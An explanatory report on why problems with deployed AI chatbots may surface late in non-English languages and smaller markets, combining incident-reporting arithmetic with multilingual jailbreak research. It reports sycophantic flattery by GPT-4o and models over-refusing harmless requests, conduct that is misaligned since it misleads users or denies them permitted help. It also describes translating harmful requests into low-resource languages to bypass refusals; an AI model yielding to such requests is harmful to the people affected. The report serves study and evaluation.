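# Language and regional gaps in discovering problems with deployed AI models

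## How problems in deployed models come to light, and what may differ by language and market

A small number of companies offer AI language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, as chatbots and assistants in hundreds of languages across most of the world. By spring 2025 one of these products, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Developers test their models before release, but some faults appear only once many people use them. Most of the testing, and most of the later press coverage and record-keeping, is in English. Faults may therefore come to light more slowly among people who use other languages, or who live in countries that developers and journalists watch less closely.

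Developers and auditors treat a lack of reported problems as evidence that a model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that its earlier models had been used so widely that signs of dangerous goals would probably have surfaced, and that none had. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the overall conclusion but added that it would have been less confident if the newest model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Both documents concern sabotage by an AI system rather than more ordinary problems such as rude replies. But any inference from "no reports" to "no problem" (the track-record argument) is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, and Anthropic made its own version depend on "significant visibility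 into its use". Wider use adds little to that visibility if nobody is looking for problems among the new users.

### Models, safety training and safety cases

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. The developer then trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes replies to prompts, the developer rates them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight on each signal shapes the resulting model. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests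 and behave acceptably. The process does not guarantee that behavior learned from English examples will hold in Yoruba, so this has to be tested.

A model is deployed once its developer has released it to users or started using it for real tasks. A behavioural problem is a recurring way in which a deployed model acts against its developer's stated intentions or its users' interests, for example by threatening users or complying with harmful requests. Flattery can also qualify, as when an April 2025 update made GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. OpenAI found that it was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The definition requires a problem to recur because one strange reply could be chance, which is also part of why a single complaint is so hard to act on.

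Evidence about such problems, or the lack of it, feeds into decisions through safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, for example, whether to release the system. A safety case has four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

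*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from safety-critical engineering that requires a safety case to show safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model. A safety case with that scope makes a claim about Tamil conversations as well as English ones, whatever language the evidence came from. Critics have long complained that safety cases can give false assurance, and it seems fairly easy for a worldwide claim based on thin evidence to do so.

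### Who finds the problems

After release, a problem can come to light by four main routes:

- Users complain, through a feedback button, a support form or a public post.
- Journalists take up a story, as with GPT‑4o's flattery, about which several had already contacted the software developer and blogger Simon Willison when Willison (2025) wrote about it on 30 April.
- Outside researchers test the model, and can catch what the developer did not: METR noted low-severity misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.
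- The developer monitors use, as OpenAI did in the two days after it finished rolling out the April update.

These routes are not fully independent, because part of a developer's own monitoring can depend on users submitting feedback. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

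Legal reporting duties do little so far to bring problems to light. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found mandatory reporting of AI incidents only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027. The two American laws apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. Most likely, none of these laws would require a report about a chatbot that insults its users in Swahili.

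### Three quantities behind a count of reports

Suppose that twelve reports of some problem arrive from one country and none from another. The obvious reading is that the first country has the problem and the second does not. Mengesha and colleagues explain why that reading fails: a raw count mixes up how much people use a system, how often harm occurs per use, and how readily anyone observes and reports it. For conversations with a language model one can write this as a product:

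expected number of reports = N × r × q

Here N is exposure, the number of conversations in which the problem could occur. The occurrence rate, r, is the share of those conversations in which it does occur. The reporting probability, q, is the chance that an occurrence leads to a report that reaches someone able to recognise the problem. The following example uses invented figures to show how much information a count of reports can leave out.

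| Group of users | Conversations (N) | Occurrence rate (r) | Occurrences (N × r) | Reporting probability (q) | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| B | 10 million | 10 in a million | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| C | 10 million | 100 in a million | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

People in group C encounter the problem a hundred times as often as people in group A, but the two groups produce the same number of reports.

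In one real case, reported incidents rose while the estimated occurrence rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm contain a reply that encourages it or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news articles, held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and statistics on chatbot use to estimate that exposure, the number of relevant conversations, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. They estimated that conversations with a bad reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the occurrence rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

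The rest of the sixfold rise must come from reporting. Dividing entries by bad conversations gives fewer than one entry per million in 2024 and three per million in 2025, an increase of about 3.6 times. Someone with only the database would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, but the estimates suggest they were becoming less so. I would not rely on the exact figures. They apply ChatGPT's numbers to every chatbot, half of the 2025 entries were safety tests or broad narratives rather than individual cases, and the researchers' simulation gave only a 59% probability to their classification of growing use with falling harm per use. These estimates are also for the United States, where at least some data were available. The researchers note that for most types of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public.

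The reporting probability also varies with the kind of problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, warns that incident records favour acute and alarming events, while a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces anything a person could report. Reporting probably varies with place and language too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases that rely on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. Under the definition of q, a clear complaint written in Hausa does not count as a report if it lands in a queue that no Hausa reader checks.

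### Discovery latency and its two parts

Discovery latency is the time from a problem's first occurrence in use to its recognition by the developer or the public. The European Commission's incident reporting already collects similar information, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), with separate dates for when an incident started and when it was detected. It helps to divide the interval at the first report, which separates the time before anyone who could act has heard of the problem from the time when someone has the information but has not yet seen what it means.

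An incident at Anthropic in August 2025 shows that a developer can take longer to investigate a problem than users take to report it. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Users started complaining within days, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, because the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback and its evaluations did not detect the decline. By then there were two more bugs, and the symptoms differed across platforms. These were infrastructure faults rather than behaviour the model had learned, but user complaints about either kind of problem go through the same process.

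Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) dates the first change to 4 March and adds that each change affected a different slice of traffic, so users described very different symptoms. The problems took weeks to resolve even though programmers are about as well placed as any users to describe a software fault.

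GPT‑4o's flattery came to light much faster because the change was conspicuous and reached an enormous number of people at once. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company's pre-release checks had missed the problem. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, the small trial with users went well, and it overrode a few expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off.

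The number of conversations in a language accounts for much of the difference in how quickly problems come to light. If a group of users holds n conversations a day, reports arrive on average once every 1/(n × r × q) days. Suppose a problem occurs in 10 of every million conversations and has a 2% chance of being reported each time. A language with a million conversations a day produces a report every 5 days, while one with 20,000 produces a report every 250 days, even without neglect or bias. If the developer needs ten similar reports to tell a pattern from noise, the wait is 50 days for the larger language and almost seven years for the smaller one, which is far longer than a chatbot model usually stays in service.

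Slow discovery in small groups of users does harm when the problem occurs only or mostly in those groups. When a problem is the same in every language, the largest group of users finds it, and one fix reaches everyone. The rollback of GPT‑4o, for example, did not depend on complaints in Finnish.

### A language gap and a market gap

Non-English users and users in smaller markets are overlapping groups that face different difficulties. A market here means a country or region where a company offers its product, and a small market may share its language with larger ones.

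The first is a woman in India who talks to a chatbot in English. English gets the most safety training and testing, so the model probably behaves with her much as it does with an American, except perhaps on local subjects. Any engineer in San Francisco can read her complaint, but she may have no one nearby to pass it on. India has no comprehensive AI law, as *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) points out, and no duty to report AI incidents. If the developer has few staff or press contacts there, her complaint can stay on a forum without reaching it. This is a market gap, and the best-known possible real example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot in India.

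The second is a man in Los Angeles who talks to the same chatbot in Persian. He lives in one of the most closely watched markets, within reach of American reporters and courts. But safety training may work less well in Persian, and a reviewer who reads only English can't understand his screenshot. He can retell the story in English, but his translation may not convey a veiled threat. This language gap is likely to be even wider for speakers of a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text available for training and testing, however many people speak it.

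Language gaps and regional gaps need different remedies. Persian safety tests would help the man in Los Angeles but not the woman in India, and a staffed reporting office in Delhi would help her but not him. An Assamese speaker in Guwahati might need both Assamese tests and the reporting office. The distinction also affects what incident data can show. A table of incidents by country counts the Persian speaker under the United States, without separating him from English speakers.

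### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that problems surface late outside English contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One is that problems are more frequent outside English, which means r is higher. Researchers can test this without waiting for user complaints by putting the same harmful requests to a model in many languages and comparing the bypass rate, the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. However, such tests only measure what happens when somebody tries to cause trouble, while r also covers ordinary conversations.

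Another possibility is that q is lower, meaning that people report problems less often or that their reports reach the right person less often. This is harder to establish, because a low count of reports could also result from a low r or little use. Separating these explanations requires either figures on conversations by language and country, most of which developers hold, or an independent measure of how often the problem occurs.

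The remaining claim is that problems in other languages or countries are recognized later. Testing it requires knowing when a problem began, when someone first reported it, and when the developer or the public understood it. A long delay alone would not show that anyone ignored foreign users, since recognition takes longer when few users are affected, and English-speaking programmers also waited weeks. Stronger evidence would be a case in which someone reported a problem in another language or from another country, but the developer or the public recognized it only after the same problem appeared somewhere more closely watched.

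## Whether safety training carries over to other languages

Researchers have compared bypass rates across languages since 2023, and most have found that models refuse less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. A large study from 2026 found the opposite in more than a third of the model versions it covered.

### How a model can answer what it should refuse

A model learns most of what it knows about a language before safety training. If the text it learns from at that stage contains enough Swahili, it can understand a question in Swahili and write a usable reply. It learns to refuse later, mostly from English examples. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and when they do, it covers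 only a handful of high-resource ones. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, so it should know how they train their models, though the brief gives no figures for any company.

The refusal therefore has to carry over from English, which can happen only if the model treats the Swahili request as the same kind of request as the English ones it learned to refuse. Models represent a concept in partly similar ways across languages, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a closer match for abstract concepts than for physical ones. Where the match is poor, a model may understand enough to answer but miss the signs that should make it refuse. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to a language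 but its safety training does not.

On this account, refusals should be weakest in languages that a model knows partly but not well, so the bypass rate should not simply rise as the amount of text in a language falls. A model that barely knows a language can't give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not, while one that knows it well will probably recognise a harmful request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers languages near the bottom of that range. It tests six models on 400 requests, each in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for harmfulness and comprehension. In Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, most models refused less often and gave harmful answers more often than in English. But where a model understood little, much of its apparent safety came from failing to engage with the request.

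Translating the safety examples is the obvious remedy, but the evidence on it is mixed. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports experiments with safety data translated into several languages, and concludes that low-resource languages need more than this kind of training. It traces the weakness to how little text in those languages was in the models' initial training data. However, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that training on multilingual data can improve safety without lowering general performance. Both could be right if translated examples help mainly in languages the model already handles fairly well.

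In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and also blame uneven early training and a shortage of native speakers' judgments about which replies are better. In one experiment they describe, further training on harmless text in a new language weakened a model's refusals. A regional company that adapts a model to its own language could lose part of the original safety training in this way, and the original developer's tests would not detect the loss.

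### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues produced the best-known early result. They machine-translated 520 harmful requests from English into twelve languages, four of them low-resource, and put them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Human annotators sorted the replies by whether GPT-4 engaged with the request, refused it, or wrote something unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English. In the low-resource languages the share ranged from 16% to 53%, and in two of them it was close to half. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of those four languages.

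That figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If GPT-4 had failed on the same requests in every language, the combined rate would have equalled the highest rate for any single language, 53%. If its failures in one language had been unrelated to those in another, the combined rate would have been about 84%. The actual rate is close to 84%, so the failures were spread widely over the requests.

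The combined figure of 79% describes an attacker who can keep switching languages until one works. A person who speaks only one of the four languages faces that language's own rate, and these rates averaged 35%. The single-language rates are therefore the relevant ones for ordinary users. Comparing 79% with the English result is also unfair, because the 79% allows four attempts and the English result allows one. Yong and colleagues combined four high-resource languages in the same way and got 11%, so a large gap remains when the number of attempts is equal.

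Developers appear to have closed much of this gap since then. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single translated requests now rarely get harmful answers from commercial models, and that language had no significant effect. The study used only 47 requests, so it could have missed a moderate difference between languages.

### Wider and newer tests

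The test with the widest range of languages is *Global Security Blind Spots* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data. It put harmful requests to ten models in 79 languages, for a total of 210,000 pairs of model and request, or roughly 265 requests per model in each language if they were spread evenly. Welo Data reports that refusals were strongest in English and that a request in a low-resource language could be four to five times as likely to get a harmful response. For hate and discrimination, the share of unsafe replies rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. Safety declined much less in some models than in others.

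These differences are large and conflict with the finding of Marx and Dunaiski. Welo Data has a commercial interest in a gap that its products could fill, and its announcement does not name any of the ten models or say who graded the replies. The 40% to 50% figure applies to several languages in one category of harm, so it is not an average over all 79.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test with a more modest estimate. The test gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 replies were unsafe (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. If the true English rate were also 9.3% and the requests were independent, 75 safe replies in a row would happen less than once in a thousand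 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is less certain, because the requests were machine-translated and some of the Yoruba labels were never checked by a Yoruba speaker.

*A Translational Note* compares its 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and describes the difference as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is poor because the newer figure is an average over single languages, while the older one counts success in any of four languages and is for GPT-4, a much larger model. Counted the 2023 way, the newer result would be between 11% and 47%, depending on how much the requests that drew unsafe replies overlapped across languages. Safety training may well have improved, but these two figures can't show by how much.

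### Separating the causes of a failure

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Javanese after refusing it in English. The model may be weak in Javanese generally, or that request may be hard to recognise in Javanese. Javanese may also be difficult for every model. A bypass rate combines the effects of these causes, and Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them in their study.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a public set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They ran most of the models at four settings of the controls for how random replies are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million replies. Overall bypass rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

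The analysis borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the pupil is a model and a correct answer is a safe reply:

P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
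|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness | Model |
| δ | Extra strength or weakness of a model in one language | Model and language |
| β | Difficulty of the request in English | Request |
| γ | Difficulty of the language for all models | Language |
| τ | Gap specific to one request in one language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer from less safe models | Request |

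In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2, the model replies safely in English with probability σ(3), about 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5, this probability falls to 92%. If the request also has a τ of 2 in that language, the probability falls to 62%, while the model's other refusals in the language stay close to their English level.

The data alone can't distinguish a difficult language from one in which every request has a gap, because raising γ by one unit and lowering every τ by one leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing 40 anchor requests whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and holding their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small. In simulations, this selection method worked well when the gaps ran equally in both directions, but it did worse than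 random choice when half of the requests had gaps, all in the same direction. The separation between a language's overall difficulty and the gaps for individual requests is therefore an estimate that depends on the anchors.

Request-specific gaps were most common in the two lowest-resource languages, where 34% and 44% of requests were harder than in English after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. Language and type of harm explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was between individual requests. This fits the 2023 result, in which failures in different languages also fell largely on different requests. A developer who tries a few dozen requests in each language could therefore easily miss the ones that fail.

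Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on replies they had held back. For a language left out of the fitting, it ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while predictions from average rates by language did no better than chance. For a developer left out of the fitting, a table of past rates for each request and language did slightly better than the formula. The formula therefore has some use for untested languages, but less for a new developer's models.

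### Models that fail more often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest bypass rate in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Different settings of the same model are not independent evidence, but counting only one configuration per model gives a similar share, 6 out of 16. The count also stays between 19 and 22 out of 61 when any other language replaces English as the reference.

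The Grok models account for most of the effect. Together, they gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. In the versions that reply without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. To check whether the models had failed to understand Bengali, Zhang and colleagues used another model to look for signs of incomprehension. It found them in 2.2% of the Grok replies it checked, and removing those replies changed the bypass rates by less than one percentage point.

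They repeated the analysis on a second set of requests, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that were worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations dropped out. A higher bypass rate in English therefore seems fairly common, but whether a particular model has one depends on the requests used.

Nobody has yet explained the pattern. The requests in MultiJail were written in English and then translated, and a request may work best in its original language. Zhang and colleagues doubt this is the cause, partly because the result recurred on XSafety, which used a different translation method. But XSafety's requests are also translated, so the second result does not rule it out. Another possibility is that developers struck different balances between helpfulness and caution, and that this affected English most.

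Welo Data's claim that safety is strongest in English and weakens in other languages "across models" is hard to reconcile with these results. The choice of languages may explain part of the difference. Even the lowest-resource languages in MultiJail, such as Swahili and Javanese, have tens of millions of speakers, and Welo Data's 79 languages probably include many in which models are far weaker. Still, the conflict is enough to show that developers can't assume a model is safest in English, and they have to test whether it behaves worse in a language such as Bengali.

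### Errors in translation and grading

Translation can create a gap by changing the request. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated requests in MultiJail and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably faulty. In one of the worst cases, the Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming up a car. Answering that question is harmless, but the grader may still mark the reply as unsafe. This request produced the largest gaps in the study. Across all requests, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so Zhang and colleagues think mistranslation accounts for extreme cases more than for the general pattern.

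Some requests have problems that better translation could not fix. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and thought that 12 had lost something because of cultural differences, for instance by mentioning an American identity number. The automated checker also rated about one in seven of the original English requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model loses marks for safety if it answers such a question, even though refusing would be worse.

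Incoherent replies are another difficulty, because the bypass rate depends on how a grader classifies them. In one of the low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tested, GPT-4 engaged with 29% of the requests, refused 5% and gave unclear replies to 67%. The researchers reported a bypass rate of 29%. Leaving out the unclear replies would raise it to 86%, and counting them as unsafe would raise it to 95%.

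This matters most for small models and very low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers that small and mid-sized models gave in Igbo and Swahili while using outside tools. In one condition, 35% of the checked answers were garbled or barely fluent, and another 9% misunderstood the request. A further 17% were too general to act on, which could mean that the model failed or that it withheld help without saying so. Because most of the answers fell into one of these groups, a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that the models had learned to refuse.

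Automated graders can be less reliable in other languages, so a gap of two or three points between languages could come from the grader. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's grades on 93% and 97% of 300 replies, but that is only 30 replies per language, and the annotators relied on machine translation outside English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the bypass rate of one GPT model rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same replies. Three automated graders disagreed about whether a reply was safe in 16% of Javanese cases and just under 10% of English ones.

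Governments have run into the same problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise that compared an automated grader with human annotators in ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the two differed materially in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is not a low-resource language, so plentiful text does not by itself make a grader reliable.

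Rankings of models also depend on how researchers summarise the results. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the 61 configurations by estimated robustness (θ) instead of the overall bypass rate, 43% moved by ten places or more, although the two rankings agreed closely within any one language. Studies also differ on which languages are "low-resource". Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group, while Zhang and colleagues count it as low-resource.

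### Refusing harmless requests, and what developers can report

A model may also have a low bypass rate because it refuses too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives the example of GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that answered almost no harmful requests but refused a large share of harmless ones in every language tested. These unnecessary refusals are also a problem for users, and the bypass rate doesn't measure them.

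The balance between refusing safe requests and answering harmful ones can shift with the language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small downloadable models on identical requests in English and 11 other languages. One model refused harmful requests about equally well in every language, but it also refused 6.4% of the safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% of the same requests in the other languages. The other model refused too little outside English, a difference that a combined safety score would have partly hidden.

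The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report results separately by language and type of harm, along with how much the graders disagreed, instead of giving a single score. It also recommends checking an automated grader in each language before relying on it. A single score can hide large differences between languages. Suppose a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, gave one bypass rate of 2%. That could combine 1% in English with 20% in other languages, if one request in twenty was in another language. Although the 2% would be accurate for the test as a whole, a safety case based on it would badly understate the bypass rate in a language such as Tamil.

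The Forum also asks developers to test the model and the finished product separately. Many products add a filter that screens requests or replies, and the Forum says it is unclear whether the weaker results outside English come from models, filters or both. A filter might catch what the model lets through, but it might also have been trained mainly on English. *A Translational Note* cites research in which English-centred filters became much less accurate on requests fully adapted to African languages. Testing only the model therefore doesn't show how the product would respond to a user in Lagos.

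### From test requests to ordinary conversations

To see how much a gap in refusals adds to the occurrence rate, r, let h be the share of conversations that contain a harmful request, b the bypass rate, and s the rate at which the problem occurs in all other conversations. Then

r = h × b + (1 − h) × s

Suppose that one conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, and that the bypass rate is 2% in English and 10% in another language. The model then gives 20 harmful answers per million conversations in English and 100 in the other language. If other failures occur 500 times per million conversations in both languages, the totals are 520 and 600. A fivefold gap in the test therefore means about 15% more failures for users. These figures are invented, and a different share of harmful requests or rate of other failures would change the result a great deal.

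The value of s in the other language is unknown, and refusal tests don't help estimate it. The MultiJail paper distinguishes people who set out to obtain harmful answers from people who receive them unintentionally. The requests in the test sets also represent actual use poorly, because researchers chose them to cover types of harm and mostly translated them from English. They leave out questions like that of a parent in Dhaka who asks in Bengali how much medicine to give a feverish child, and a model that refuses every harmful request in Bengali could still get the dose wrong.

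## Problems that users meet in ordinary use in other languages

Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot were not trying to bypass its safeguards. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the MultiJail paper, defines an intentional case, in which the user adds an instruction meant to override the model's safety training, and an unintentional case, in which the user asks in their own language and gets an answer the model would have withheld in English. The paper's opening example is a person who asks ChatGPT how to self-harm without anyone noticing. ChatGPT refused in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

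### Harmful requests without a deliberate attack

To test the unintentional case, Deng and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 315 translated requests with no added text. The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | English | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
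| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

From these figures, Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. The high-resource group consists of Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and excludes English. The low-resource rates are 24 times the English rate for ChatGPT and 11 times for GPT-4, but those ratios are based on only two unsafe English answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4.

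Bengali also has a large effect on the ChatGPT result. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali requests, but the average for Swahili and Javanese, the other two low-resource languages, was about 8%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's result depends less on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average is about 9%, compared with 3.6% for the high-resource group.

The label "unintentional" fits this test only loosely, because 15 of the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the other 300 came from conversations in which people were trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Each request was also in a single language, whereas *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people in the Global South often mix two, such as Hindi and English, in one conversation. Both models tested are long out of date, and newer tests of bypass rates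 have given conflicting results on whether English is still the safest language.

### Old news and missing sources in Persian

A more recent comparison used questions that a member of the public might ask. Between 9 and 30 March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, questioned four chatbots about the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, staff put eight prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, ten times each in English and in Persian. That makes 640 answers, but ADL reports 800. Ten prompts would give 800, and one of the published examples is labelled "Prompt 10".

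ADL staff used a language model to summarise each set of answers, then read the answers themselves. They compared the two sets for completeness, relevance, nuance, factual grounding and rejection of antisemitic ideas, without giving numerical scores. They judged the English answers better on every count for every chatbot.

Some of the Persian answers lacked information that the English answers included. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. When asked in English whether Americans were dying for Israel, Claude gave the date of the first strikes and a casualty count. When asked in Persian, it described what American support would probably look like if a war broke out. (ADL's summary attributes this Persian answer to Gemini, but its appendix attributes it to Claude.) However, at least one of Claude's Persian answers that ADL printed did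 report that a war was under way.

ADL could not explain why the Persian answers missed recent events. The products may have searched the web less often when the question was in Persian, which would account for both the missing links and the old news. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions in seven languages, found a similar pattern. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited none in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of training data probably does not fully explain the pattern. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, which suggests that the drop depends on how a company builds its product. These counts do not measure the quality of the sources.

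The ADL study has serious limits, most of which ADL acknowledges. ADL, an advocacy group, chose the questions and judged the answers using what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. It wrote the prompts to reflect a user who had already encountered conspiracy theories, so they do not represent neutral questions about the war. Staff read the Persian answers in an English translation by a Gemini model, though Gemini was one of the model families being tested. A native speaker checked only a random sample of 20, plus some key answers. Translation can easily make a statement sound softer or firmer than the original. The missing links in ChatGPT's answers are better evidence than the judgments of tone, because neither the translation nor anyone's view of antisemitism could have caused them. However, the link counts are also incomplete, because copying Claude's answers removed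 its citations.

### When a difference is a fault

Answers in two languages can differ without either being wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* described such differences in real use. The study sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a task with no single right answer, such as giving advice about a job. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on the Claude website.

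Claude then labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity, its replies expressed in each conversation. A statistical technique produced four scales by grouping values that tended to occur together. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that the results would not merely reflect people asking for different things in different languages.

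| Scale | One end | Other end | Languages at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user's wishes | Guarding against risk and harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and positive framing | Accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in detail | Doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
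| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty and errors | Giving a polished, confident result | Dutch; Indonesian |

The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, labelled them. Anthropic checked whether the labels were biased by language but could not fully rule this out. If the labelling model counted an ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth, for instance, part of the measured difference between languages would come from the labelling.

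Anthropic is not sure how much of the variation in Claude's values across languages is desirable. Its published principles for Claude do not specify how values should vary by language, so they can't be used to decide which differences count as problems. The differences then have to be judged by whether they leave users in some languages worse off.

Polite phrasing and humour in Hindi probably suit many Hindi speakers, but leaving a mistake uncorrected does not serve them if Claude would have corrected it in Russian. The scale from warmth to rigour can't separate these cases. Its rigorous end includes challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence, so replies can score as warmer because Claude is friendlier or because it corrects less.

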